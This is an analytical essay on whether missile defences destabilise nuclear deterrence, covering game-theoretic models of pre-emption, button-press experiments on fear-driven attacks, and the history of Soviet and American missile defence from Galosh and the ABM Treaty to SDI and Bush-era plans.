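If each country would lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, the threshold is 0.60 and peace survives. If the losses are 20 and 80, the threshold is 0.25 and peace fails, even though both countries prefer peace. Under this rule, defences on both sides help only if they reduce the loss from being struck first by more than twice as much as they reduce the loss from striking first. The 400 interceptors in the earlier example don't do this, because they stop 320 warheads in a full attack, which is less than twice the 240 they stop in a weakened retaliation.

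Chassang and Padró i Miquel then examined defences directly in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008). They were responding to the American government's position that the missile defences it had begun to deploy could not threaten stability because they would only reduce the damage from an incoming strike.

In their model, two countries choose in every period whether to attack. Each gets π in a period of peace. In a surprise attack, the attacker gets f and the victim gets s, and if both attack, each gets w, where f > w > s. After any attack, both sides fight in every later period. A payoff in the next period counts only δ times as much as one now, so a patient country has a δ close to 1. A defence has three effects:

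- It takes µf from a country that makes a surprise attack on the owner.
- It adds µw to the owner's payoff in any period when both sides are fighting.
- It adds µs to the owner's payoff when the owner suffers a surprise attack.

If both countries know exactly what peace is worth, they can keep it when

π/(1 − δ) > f + δw/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of permanent peace, and the right side is the value of a surprise attack followed by permanent war. A defence on one side raises w for its owner, so it always makes peace harder to keep. The defence's value to the victim of a surprise attack does not matter, because neither country expects such an attack.

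That value does matter when the countries have slightly different private estimates. If Π is the total value of permanent peace, F of striking first, W of a war that both sides start together and S of suffering a surprise attack, peace survives when both countries prefer it to striking first and

(Π − F₁)(Π − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

The brackets on the left show what each country would lose by attacking a peaceful rival. Those on the right show what each would lose by failing to attack an aggressive one. Because the right side multiplies the two countries' reasons for fear, reassuring one country also reduces the effect of the other's fear. A defence on one side makes peace easier to keep if

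µs > µw/(1 − δ) − µf + δµwµf/[(1 − δ)(w − s)]

Chassang and Padró i Miquel considered defence on one side only, but their payoffs also give a condition for two equally defended countries, which is the same without the last term:

µs > µw/(1 − δ) − µf

Suppose f is 8, w is 2, s is 0, δ is 0.5, and µw and µf are both 1. The table shows how much peace must be worth in each period for it to last.

| | No defence | One country defended | Both defended |
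|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the value of peace exactly | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Private estimates, defence adds 2.5 for a surprised owner | 6 | 5.71 | 5.25 |
| Private estimates, defence adds 1.2 for a surprised owner | 6 | 6.07 | 5.9 |

A one-sided defence thus helps when it is especially useful to a country taken by surprise, and otherwise does harm. Two-sided defence does better in every row, because each country's defence also reduces what the other could gain from a surprise attack.

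The results are worse for patient countries because a defence's owner benefits from µw in every later period of the war, whoever started it, but from µs only in the first period. In this example, once δ passes two-thirds, a one-sided defence can help only if it makes suffering a surprise attack no worse than attacking at the same time as the enemy. When both countries have defences, the limit is three-quarters. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that one-sided defences would probably be destabilising in most cases.

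They preferred alliances that help a country only if it is attacked. Such an alliance makes its members less afraid of surprise attack without protecting them from retaliation if they start the war, whereas an interceptor protects its owner whoever started it. The alliance has this advantage only if the allies can tell who attacked first, which may be difficult when both sides claim to be defending themselves.

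### Models that give other answers

The pessimism about patient countries depends on the assumption that war never ends. Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, objected that countries with large nuclear arsenals would destroy each other too quickly for an endless war. In their model, an attack brings one period of punishment, after which peace can return. They found that equal shields don't affect whether peace lasts, but unequal shields make peace harder to keep.

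Equal shields make no difference in this model because they reduce the temptation to attack and the punishment for attacking in the same proportion. This assumption is reasonable for a defence that stops a fixed share of any attack, but not for one that can run out of interceptors. The model also assumes that two countries can return to normal after a round of nuclear punishment, which is hard to imagine. The finding about unequal shields seems to depend less on these details, since Chassang and Padró i Miquel also reached it for the case where both sides know the value of peace.

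Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour modelled the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1988 and, according to Giacomello and Lambertini, also concluded that shields were destabilising. They based their model on chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. Some of the model's outcomes depend on threats that a rational country would not carry out. Kilgour later worked with Frank Zagare on a theory that allows only threats a country would prefer to carry out. In that theory, a one-sided shield can strengthen deterrence, though it may leave the other side dissatisfied with the status quo.

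Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, explain how a shield might make a rival either more cautious or more aggressive. In their model, two countries dispute a territory, and each can issue a challenge it cannot withdraw. A defence that makes war less damaging to its owner can make that owner more willing to challenge its rival, or less willing to give way when challenged. If the dispute resembles the game of chicken, the rival backs down when it faces a tougher owner. If each side is aggressive mainly because it fears the other, a tougher owner can make the rival more aggressive.

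High costs of war tend to produce a game of chicken in this model, so Baliga and Sjöström find it plausible to see the Cold War as a series of such games. But they add that high costs could have the opposite effect if the countries feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, the danger that worried Schelling. Robert Powell's model of limited defence, also about bargaining in a crisis, likewise makes the defended country more assertive.

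Schelling's concern is therefore best supported by models in which countries fear a surprise attack and the defence protects an aggressor from retaliation. It has the least support where the main danger is that one side will push too hard because it expects the other to back down. Even then, a situation that the defended country considers stable may seem coercive to its rival.

### Pressing the red button

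Psychologists have tested whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each member of a pair 1,500 yen and sixty seconds to decide whether to press a button. If neither pressed it, both kept the money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could not strike back. About half the participants attacked. When only one member of the pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, 1 of 26 attacked.

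In the earlier threshold, *a* is 100 and *b* is 1,000, so a player who could be sure of pressing first should attack once the chance of being attacked exceeds 10 per cent. If both may press and each is equally likely to be quicker, the threshold is about 18 per cent. About half the participants did attack, so attacking led to smaller losses on average, and the fearful players were right to be afraid, but only because so many others were too.

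The same researchers repeated the experiment with smaller stakes in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017). They gave 176 Japanese students 1,000 yen each and reduced the loss from an attack to 500 yen. This raised the threshold to about 33 per cent, and only 34 students (19.3 per cent) attacked, so waiting was now the better choice. Only 5 of the attackers said they would be happier with a successful attack than with mutual restraint. Attackers were also more worried beforehand that the other player would press first. Students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other group, though the groups were based only on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

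Later results are more mixed. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* found that 56.5 per cent of participants attacked when both players could attack. Fear still made a difference, but 32.4 per cent attacked even when the other player could not hurt them. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, expected people to attack most often when they faced a group, but found the highest rate when a group of three faced one person. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, found that a threat made people in groups more afraid without changing how often they attacked.

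Some experiments offered participants a way to protect themselves. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, when both players could attack, 46.4 per cent chose a protective button and only 13.0 per cent still attacked. *War or Peace?* found that most of the American, Chinese and Japanese participants who had attacked switched to a defensive option when they had one. Only 15 per cent of the Chinese participants kept attacking Japanese players, and 24 per cent of the Japanese participants kept attacking Chinese players.

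Each player had to choose between protecting themselves and attacking, but a country with interceptors and accurate missiles can do both, which is what worries its rival. The result therefore doesn't show that missile defence makes attack less likely, even if people who can only protect themselves have less reason to attack. An experiment closer to Schelling's problem would let players buy protection first and then test whether they or their opponents became more likely to attack.

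Time and trust may also affect governments more than these one-minute games can show. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, one player could permanently disarm the other and wipe out that player's earnings. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, found that participants made fewer preventive attacks when the coming shift in power was smaller and when they could communicate.

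None of this evidence establishes how likely a government is to start a nuclear war. The players risked only a few dollars, and in the button games an attack cost little and always disarmed the victim completely. Those conditions resemble Schelling's example of two gunfighters more than two countries with submarines at sea, which could still retaliate after an attack. Officials can also telephone the other side, move their forces or ask for more evidence. The experiments do show that some people who prefer peace will attack out of fear when an attack costs little and is certain to disarm the other side.

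### How rarely governments pre-empt

Pre-emptive wars have been rare, which suggests that fear of attack does not easily lead to attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Even these three are debatable, since governments that start wars usually have several motives.

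*How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* points out that leaders often invent or exaggerate a threat, and finds that appeals to self-defence increase support for a fight. A count of pre-emptive attacks based on leaders' public justifications would therefore make them look much more common than they are.

Governments have sometimes waited even when they were almost sure that an attack was coming. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff asked for permission to strike Syria before Egypt and Syria could attack. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused, largely because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if it fired first. Losing an ally is one of the harms of striking first, so it raises the threshold for doing so, and a missile defence does nothing to reduce that harm.

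The rarity of such wars is compatible with Schelling's game, in which fear has no effect until it crosses a limit and then leads straight to war. Most rivals may have stayed below that limit. But the theory is hard to test because it allows for long periods of calm before a sudden war, and the record is mostly calm. The record also cannot show what a good missile defence would do, because none of the three wars was between two nuclear powers and no country in them had a defence that could stop most of the other's retaliation.

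A frightened adversary might not strike early, since governments seem far more likely to build weapons or put their forces on alert. An alert can still lead to war through a false alarm, even if nobody has decided that pre-emption is a good idea.

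## How Washington and Moscow read each other's defences, 1960s to 1980s

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each built or planned missile defences. A rival's defence can alarm a government without leading it to build more arms, and an arms build-up does not necessarily make war more likely. There is strong evidence that these defences alarmed the other side, mixed evidence that they led it to build more arms, and very little evidence that they made war more likely.

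### The missiles around Moscow

The Soviet Union displayed an interceptor missile, which NATO called Galosh, at a parade in 1964 and began deploying it around Moscow in the mid-1960s. In *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), American officials told their NATO allies that Galosh was roughly comparable to the American Spartan interceptor, though less advanced.

A second Soviet system was harder to identify. The Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to President Johnson, said that the Soviet Union had perhaps started to deploy another type of missile defence in other parts of the country. By March 1967 the officials briefing NATO thought it was probably meant to shoot down aircraft. Jervis assumed that a rival could see whether interceptors stood around a city or a missile field, but American analysts first had to work out whether these weapons were meant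 to stop missiles at all.

The United States prepared for a Soviet defence before it knew how large the defence would be. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a plan for American strategic forces, put the 1967 cost of two research programmes at $73.8 million for the Air Force and $41.3 million for the Polaris submarine missile. The programmes would let the United States deploy penetration aids, such as decoys, after detecting a Soviet defence and before facing it. American officials also justified putting several warheads on each missile partly as a way past Soviet defences. But multiple warheads also let one missile attack several targets, and the United States kept them after a treaty limited the defences.

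The draft memorandum also gave the Moscow system as a reason to decide whether to build an American defence. Two other reasons were that the Soviet Union was deploying protected missiles faster than forecast and that China had launched a nuclear-armed missile with a range of 400 miles.

McNamara opposed a missile defence against the Soviet Union. He testified to Congress in 1966 that if the United States tried to protect most of its population, the Soviet Union could add enough missiles to cancel the effect, at substantially less cost (quoted in Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, National Institute for Public Policy, 2021).

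### Kosygin defends defence

In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, discussed missile defence in London with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and foreign secretary, George Brown. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) consists mostly of notes that the British let an American official take from their record. Brown proposed that both sides stop developing missile defences. Kosygin answered that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy, and he called the American case for preferring them "obscurantism and misanthropy". He said mankind could live in peace if every country could perfect its defences.

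Kosygin nevertheless said that he fully understood how one side's defences led the other to develop new offensive weapons. He disagreed about the remedy, because he expected governments to put any money saved on defences into offensive weapons. He wanted a programme for giving up nuclear weapons altogether. He also argued that a country which built missile defences without developing its offensive weapons was concerned with defence. As noted earlier, a rival's other purchases may be better evidence of its intentions than its interceptors. By that standard neither superpower looked defensive, since both were improving their offensive missiles.

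Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. The *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* (1967) collects what they said about missile defence. At lunch on the first day, Johnson asked McNamara to explain why both countries should limit their nuclear arms. Kosygin objected to banning defences while leaving each side free to build other weapons. He said he would agree if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara replied that he had meant both.

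Two days later Kosygin still thought the proposal covered only defences. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second lunch, Johnson said he had delayed authorising a full American system to leave time for talks, and he asked twice when and where the talks could begin. Kosygin saw little chance of progress on disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

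The setting may have added to the confusion. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, discussed the meeting that August with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, and reported the conversation in a letter published by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin thought Johnson should not have asked McNamara to speak in front of so many people, and found McNamara much more convincing in private. The lunch also ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and concluded that the government had been debating the subject for some time.

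The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk. Trachtenberg and colleagues treat Kosygin's answer as evidence that Soviet leaders did not think missile defences were destabilising. The London notes suggest a narrower disagreement, because Kosygin accepted that defences encouraged the other side to build. Neither those notes nor the Glassboro extracts include any discussion of a first strike. The two sides argued about cost and the arms race, so the meetings reveal little about whether Soviet leaders saw an American defence as preparation for an attack.

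### Sentinel and Safeguard

On 18 September 1967 McNamara announced a "thin" American defence, called Sentinel, against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch. It would have put nuclear-armed interceptors at fifteen sites, ten of them near large cities, according to Brookings' *Defending America*. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the United States until 1980.

Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary in 1969, told senators that Sentinel, a missile defence system his own department had planned, was "potentially provocative". Some people had interpreted it as the beginning of a thick defence against the Soviet Union, and he said it could have served as one. Making the same argument as Schelling, he said others might think it was meant to protect American cities from "surviving Soviet missiles after a surprise attack by the United States".

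Laird also had political reasons to criticise Sentinel. People living near the proposed sites had protested because they thought the interceptors would make their neighbourhoods targets. President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same interceptor technology to protect missile silos. The change followed Schelling's distinction between defending weapons and defending cities, but one critic, Bernard Feld, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles and probably more interceptors.

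### How the two governments came to sign a treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could have one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The treaty also restricted radars and banned mobile, sea-based and space-based defences, so that neither side could quickly turn a small system into a national one. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site. The United States opened its Safeguard site in North Dakota in October 1975, and Congress voted less than two months later to close it.

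In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler explained the treaty by tracing the history of the theory of arms control. He argued that a group of American scientists and strategists developed the theory without any experience of nuclear war, that the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler called the group an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. He cited Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* as probably the most succinct statement of Schelling's theory of arms control.

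Scientists from the two countries discussed these ideas. At one meeting, while governments were still negotiating the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". According to the record published by the National Security Archive, he also wanted to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, as Kosygin had at Glassboro.

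It is harder to show that American arguments changed Soviet minds. Kosygin already understood in 1967 that defences encouraged the building of offensive weapons, so he did not need to learn this from the Americans over the next five years. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to sign the 1972 ABM Treaty. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite another analyst's view that the treaty spared it an expensive competition in a field where the United States had better technology, leaving more money for offensive missiles. Adler's account may explain the form of the agreement better than it explains why Soviet leaders wanted one.

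American motives were mixed as well. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", as the National Security Archive notes. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared the month before, gave more practical reasons: Safeguard would remain small whatever happened, Congress might not support a race in defences, and the United States could not compete in numbers of offensive missiles until 1978. An administration that expected to lose a race had good reason to limit it, whether or not it believed that mutual vulnerability made war less likely.

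Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers negotiated to preserve their dominance and prevent countries such as West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, as well as for stability. Like Gavin, he thinks the need to reassure allies kept American governments improving their offensive forces despite the treaty. Neither side agreed to limit air defences or the hunt for missile submarines, although these measures could weaken retaliation.

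### American alarm at Soviet shelters

The ABM Treaty did not cover civil defence. In the mid-1970s American critics of détente argued that the Soviet Union was preparing to survive a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, who in 1961 had dismissed Schelling's ideas about limited nuclear bargaining, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that, according to Soviet manuals, evacuation and shelters would keep deaths to a few per cent of the population. If Soviet leaders believed this, the threat of American retaliation would deter them much less.

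The CIA took a calmer view in a 1978 study. It concluded that the Soviet civil defence programme was large and would improve the leadership's chance of survival, but did not think it would make Soviet leaders more willing to risk nuclear war. President Carter's administration planned to evacuate American cities in a crisis, but Congress provided little money for this. The alarm over Soviet shelters had more effect on the American debate over offensive weapons than on civil defence. Critics in that debate used the shelters as evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

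Most of the former American officials whom Trachtenberg and colleagues interviewed still believed that the Soviet Union had wanted the ability to win a war. They also thought that its aim in seeking nuclear superiority and the means to strike pre-emptively was to deter the United States and protect itself. A state can therefore prepare to win a war while wanting to be safe, which makes a rival's shelters especially hard to interpret.

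### Reagan's speech and Andropov's reply

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan proposed a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles, so that Americans would no longer depend on the threat of retaliation. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In the extract of his speech published by the Center for History and New Media, Reagan conceded that defences paired with offensive systems "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy", and added that nobody wanted that.

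Reagan was nevertheless proposing to have both missile defences and offensive nuclear weapons. In the same speech he promised that allies could continue to rely on American offensive power, and his government was already modernising its nuclear missiles. He hoped defences would eventually make nuclear weapons unnecessary, but Soviet planners had to consider the decades in which the United States would have both.

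Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied in an interview in *Pravda* four days later. He said the plan showed that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and leave Soviet forces unable to retaliate. He also said that the 1972 treaty had inseparably linked offensive and defensive weapons. Andropov was now defending limits on defences, although Kosygin had rejected limits on defences alone sixteen years earlier. *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (Hartman, 1983) summarised the interview for Washington.

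The American ambassador, Arthur Hartman, thought this was the sharpest language any top Soviet leader had used for some time. He attributed it partly to concern about the defence plan, but also to anger at an earlier speech by Reagan and to Western accusations about Soviet missiles in Europe. Andropov was addressing the public and had good reason to present the plan in the worst light.

American intelligence agencies used similar reasoning about Soviet defences. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, quotes an American estimate of Soviet forces issued a year after the speech. The estimate predicted that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defences against a full American attack, but would value them against American retaliation weakened by a Soviet first strike. Each government thus applied to the other's defences the second premise, that a defence works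 best after its owner has attacked.

Podvig adds that Soviet leaders judged SDI together with other American weapons. The United States was improving its ability to destroy Soviet missiles and was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory very quickly. These programmes looked to Moscow like a coordinated attempt to change the balance, although each also had its own history and purpose. Together they combined counterforce with defence, which is dangerous according to Schelling's argument.

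### What the Soviet government did about SDI

Most writing on SDI has relied on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. Podvig used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party secretary responsible for the defence industry. These papers suggest that the Soviet government's public alarm in 1983 had little immediate effect on its weapons programmes. The commission that supervised military industry planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of that year, and none concerned the American plan.

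Soviet experts doubted that SDI would work soon. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons before about 2000. The Soviet defence industry still saw an opportunity, and in July 1985 it won approval for two large research programmes, one for ground-based defences and the other mainly for space weapons. They were meant to give the Soviet Union the technology for a multi-layered defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one.

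Many of the projects were older than Reagan's speech. Skif, a space laser for attacking satellites, had begun in 1976. Some leaders worried that new defences would be destabilising, but Podvig found that this worry had essentially no influence on the decision. Soviet weapons designers wanted money for their projects, and SDI gave them a better argument for it.

The Soviet government became less enthusiastic about space weapons as arms talks progressed. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, it offered large cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. It then worried that its own space weapons would weaken its negotiating position. In early 1987 officials cancelled most of the experiments planned for a test version of the Skif space weapon. The spacecraft was launched that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit, and work on its successor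 had stopped by September.

Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. In July 1987 the military and the defence industry proposed two programmes of countermeasures. These included shorter-burning engines, missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, decoys and manoeuvring warheads. One large missile would carry eight second stages, so that interceptors would face several targets soon after launch. Other weapons would attack the satellites on which an American defence would depend.

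The planners meant to use the missile countermeasures only if arms talks failed or the United States left the 1972 treaty, and the Soviet Union implemented none of them at the time. According to Podvig, having the plans gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to reduce their forces. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig concludes that SDI delayed disarmament and did not force the Soviet Union into it. He also finds no measurable strain on the Soviet economy, since most projects never got beyond paper research and the most expensive ones had begun before SDI.

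The Soviet government expressed alarm in public but privately doubted the technology, and its defence industry used the American plan to promote projects it already wanted. Planning cheap countermeasures seems to have reduced the government's fear, whereas under the simplest version of the security dilemma, fear should have grown on both sides.

### Schelling's 1985 essay

Schelling published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1985–86. In passages quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he called the 1972 treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He thought restraint, based on accepting that the world is too small for a nuclear war, was "a healthier basis for peace than unilateral efforts to build defenses". This objection to Reagan's missile defence plan applied even if Reagan had no aggressive purpose.

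Most of Schelling's criticism concerned offensive weapons. He complained that negotiators had become preoccupied with matching numbers and that nobody had given a convincing reason, apart from saving money, to prefer lower numbers. He wanted arms control to favour affordable weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption". Cameron explains that Schelling thought the talks had neglected technical changes that made a disarming first strike more feasible, such as greater accuracy and more warheads for each target.

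Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk post, agreed that counterforce weapons had done more damage than defences. He blamed powerful domestic interests, including weapons laboratories and the military services, for both governments' failure to follow Schelling's advice.

### The action-reaction dispute

McNamara believed that each side's weapons prompted the other to build more, and he called this "the action-reaction phenomenon". Some critics of missile defence went further, including the American scientist George Rathjens, who argued that virtually anything the United States did to reduce the damage from a nuclear war was likely to accelerate the arms race.

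Wohlstetter disputed this in two articles in 1974. In the second, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, he summarised 51 American forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber deployments. The Soviet Union deployed more than the middle of the defence secretary's predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the top of it in 42. The actual increase in missiles was on average at least double what officials had expected. Believers in an arms race had thought the opposite, that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces and then built too much in response.

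Wohlstetter also found that American strategic spending had fallen. Measured in 1974 dollars, the annual budget exceeded $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961, but was $6.77 billion by 1974. The total explosive power of American strategic weapons in 1972 was about the same as in 1955, and 40 percent of its peak.

The United States had more offensive warheads than before, but they were smaller. To compare different stockpiles, analysts use *equivalent megatonnage*, which raises each warhead's explosive yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds:

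equivalent megatonnage = number of warheads × yield^(2/3)

The formula allows for the energy that a large bomb wastes near its target, so one eight-megaton bomb counts as 4 and eight one-megaton bombs count as 8. Between about 1960 and 1972 the number of American offensive warheads rose by half, while their average yield fell by more than three-quarters. If all the warheads had the same yield, the area they could destroy would have fallen by about 45 per cent, close to the decline Wohlstetter found.

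Some arms-race theorists replied that the fall in spending showed the benefit of the 1972 treaty. Wohlstetter answered that spending on defences had dropped sharply years before the treaty. Others added a share of the military's general overhead to the strategic budget, but he calculated that the total still fell by about $12 billion between 1962 and 1974.

These figures refute the claim that American strategic spending was rising ever faster. They are weaker evidence about whether one side reacted to the other, because a government can spend less in total while buying new weapons to defeat a particular defence, as the United States did when it retired expensive bombers and developed penetration aids. The figures also cover only American forces, so they cannot show why the Soviet Union was building so many missiles.

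Wohlstetter's better argument against an automatic reaction was McNamara's own decision. McNamara expected the Soviet Union to answer a thick defence of American cities by building more missiles, and this expectation led him to reject the defence. Wohlstetter also cited the 1950s, when the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because it underestimated future Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs.

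Wohlstetter had another objection to the idea that aiming weapons at weapons causes arms races. He traced the idea to a study that a navy research group issued a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The group recommended aiming missiles at people because about 1,000 megatons would be enough, whereas attacking Soviet forces would take at least 10,000. American planners then expected long-range missiles to miss by three to five nautical miles, so cities were almost the only targets they could hit. Wohlstetter thought the doctrine of targeting cities had outlasted the inaccurate missiles that inspired it. He remarked that nobody had proposed that armies avoid an arms race by aiming at villages instead of each other.

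Schelling worried about the incentive to strike first, and more accurate missiles strengthen that incentive, so his reasoning does not depend on missiles being inaccurate. Wohlstetter's history is therefore stronger evidence against McNamara's prediction of an endless arms race than against Schelling's account of a crisis.

### What happened after the treaty

Trachtenberg and colleagues test a different prediction, shared by many supporters of the 1972 treaty, that the Soviet Union would build nuclear weapons more slowly once it no longer had to overcome an American defence. Soviet strategic nuclear weapons instead increased from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told Congress, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

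One piece of evidence in the study fits McNamara's theory especially poorly. Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet defence official involved in arms control, indicated that the treaty had apparently allowed the Soviet Union to have considerably more offensive weapons than it would have had without it. If he was right, limiting defences can lead a country to build more offensive weapons by freeing money for them. Kosygin had predicted much the same in London.

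The study's other evidence is less independent. It relies heavily on interviews with former American officials who had helped make or defend the policies in question and could know Soviet motives only indirectly. Several of them forcefully dismissed the opposing view.

The Soviet build-up shows that the Soviet Union did not need an American defence to prompt it to build, but a defence could still have affected what it built. It might have built even more missiles to get past one, or spent the money on interceptors. Soviet planners designed countermeasures to SDI, and American planners had done the same for the Moscow system, so defences influenced what each side developed. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept some interaction, and cite a 1995 study which found that the Soviet Union responded to American technical advances but built in large numbers mainly to keep its own arms industry busy.

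The evidence from SDI fits that distinction. Some Soviet countermeasures were a direct response to the American plan, while the July 1985 programmes owed a great deal to designers looking for work. Defences seem to have affected the kinds of weapons each side developed more clearly than the number it built. It is therefore too simple to say that every defence starts an arms race or that the Soviet Union ignored American defences.

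### Whether defences brought war closer

None of these episodes is good evidence that either government came closer to attacking because of the other's defence. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in late 1983, but it did so after American missiles began to arrive in Europe. It responded to SDI with diplomacy, research and plans for better weapons.

The history of these decades is only weak evidence against Schelling's argument, because neither side had a defence that could stop most retaliation. The United States never completed Sentinel, kept Safeguard open for a few months and never took SDI beyond research and development. The Moscow system protected one region, and the ABM Treaty limited it to 100 interceptors. Kent and Thaler calculated that the most dangerous defences were ones that could stop thousands of warheads. Each government also had years to study the other's plans, and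 neither had to decide during a crisis whether a working national defence was about to make its missiles useless.

SDI may have increased the danger indirectly. It complicated negotiations that could have reduced offensive forces sooner, and it helped to justify Soviet anti-satellite weapons, one of which was in service from April 1991 to August 1993. Podvig argues that if the two governments had not begun to disarm, such weapons and more advanced missiles would have made the nuclear balance less stable, even if SDI had never worked as Reagan hoped.

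Some of the projects survived the end of the Cold War. In 1987 Soviet designers proposed a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid interceptors, and they flew it twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004 and presented it as part of its response to the missile defence the United States was then deploying.

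## How large a missile defence must be to threaten retaliation

In May 2001, three years before Russia flew its gliding warhead, the journalist Fareed Zakaria asked Schelling, for *Newsweek*, whether President George W. Bush's missile defence plans undermined strategic stability. Schelling said they did not. In the interview, published as *Don't Oversell Missile Defense*, he described the systems of the 1960s and early 1970s as "complements to an offensive force", but said Bush's plan was a defence against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. He said Russia could inflict unacceptable harm on the United States even after suffering a first strike, and that no defence the United States could develop would change that.

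Schelling objected mainly to Bush presenting the system as a shield for the whole nation, which it was not. He thought this had reduced goodwill toward the United States around the world.

Schelling was less reassuring about China. He doubted that its forces could survive an American first strike even if the United States had no missile defence. If that weakness drove China to build more missiles, it would do so with or without an American defence. He added that stability might improve if China, like Russia, gained a secure retaliatory force, but he advised against making that argument to Congress. In 1960 he had wanted the Soviet Union to have hidden submarines, also for the sake of stability.

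Schelling ended by accusing the critics of missile defence of inconsistency. He agreed with them that the research had produced very little, but argued that a system that didn't work could hardly be as destabilising as they claimed.

### Defences that may not work

A missile defence that everyone knows is useless gives neither side a new reason to strike first. But no one knows this about a real defence, and the two sides have reason to err in opposite directions when they estimate how well it would work.

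Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, reported that American interceptors had hit their targets above the atmosphere in only five of 21 attempts. The planned system also had to pick out a warhead among decoys. In space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker could put the warhead inside a balloon too, so that all the objects looked nearly the same. Glaser and Fetter concluded that any country able to build a long-range nuclear missile could probably defeat the defence this way. They still expected Russia to worry about the system, because military planners assume the worst when they judge whether their own deterrent is adequate.

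Suppose Russian planners want to be sure of landing 100 warheads after an American first strike that leaves them 150, and the United States has 100 interceptors. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that the interceptors will stop nothing and a 10 per cent chance that each will stop one warhead. On average 140 warheads would land, which is more than the planners need. But there is a 10 per cent chance that only 50 would land, so planners who must guarantee 100 will ask for more missiles.

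The American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, relied on the same kind of uncertainty. Friedman (2001) reported in *Who's Crazy Here?* that Rumsfeld thought an imperfect shield would be worth having because potential enemies could never know whether it would work. If that doubt can restrain North Korea, it can also alarm Russia. Bush's government was therefore also inconsistent in wanting the first effect without the second.

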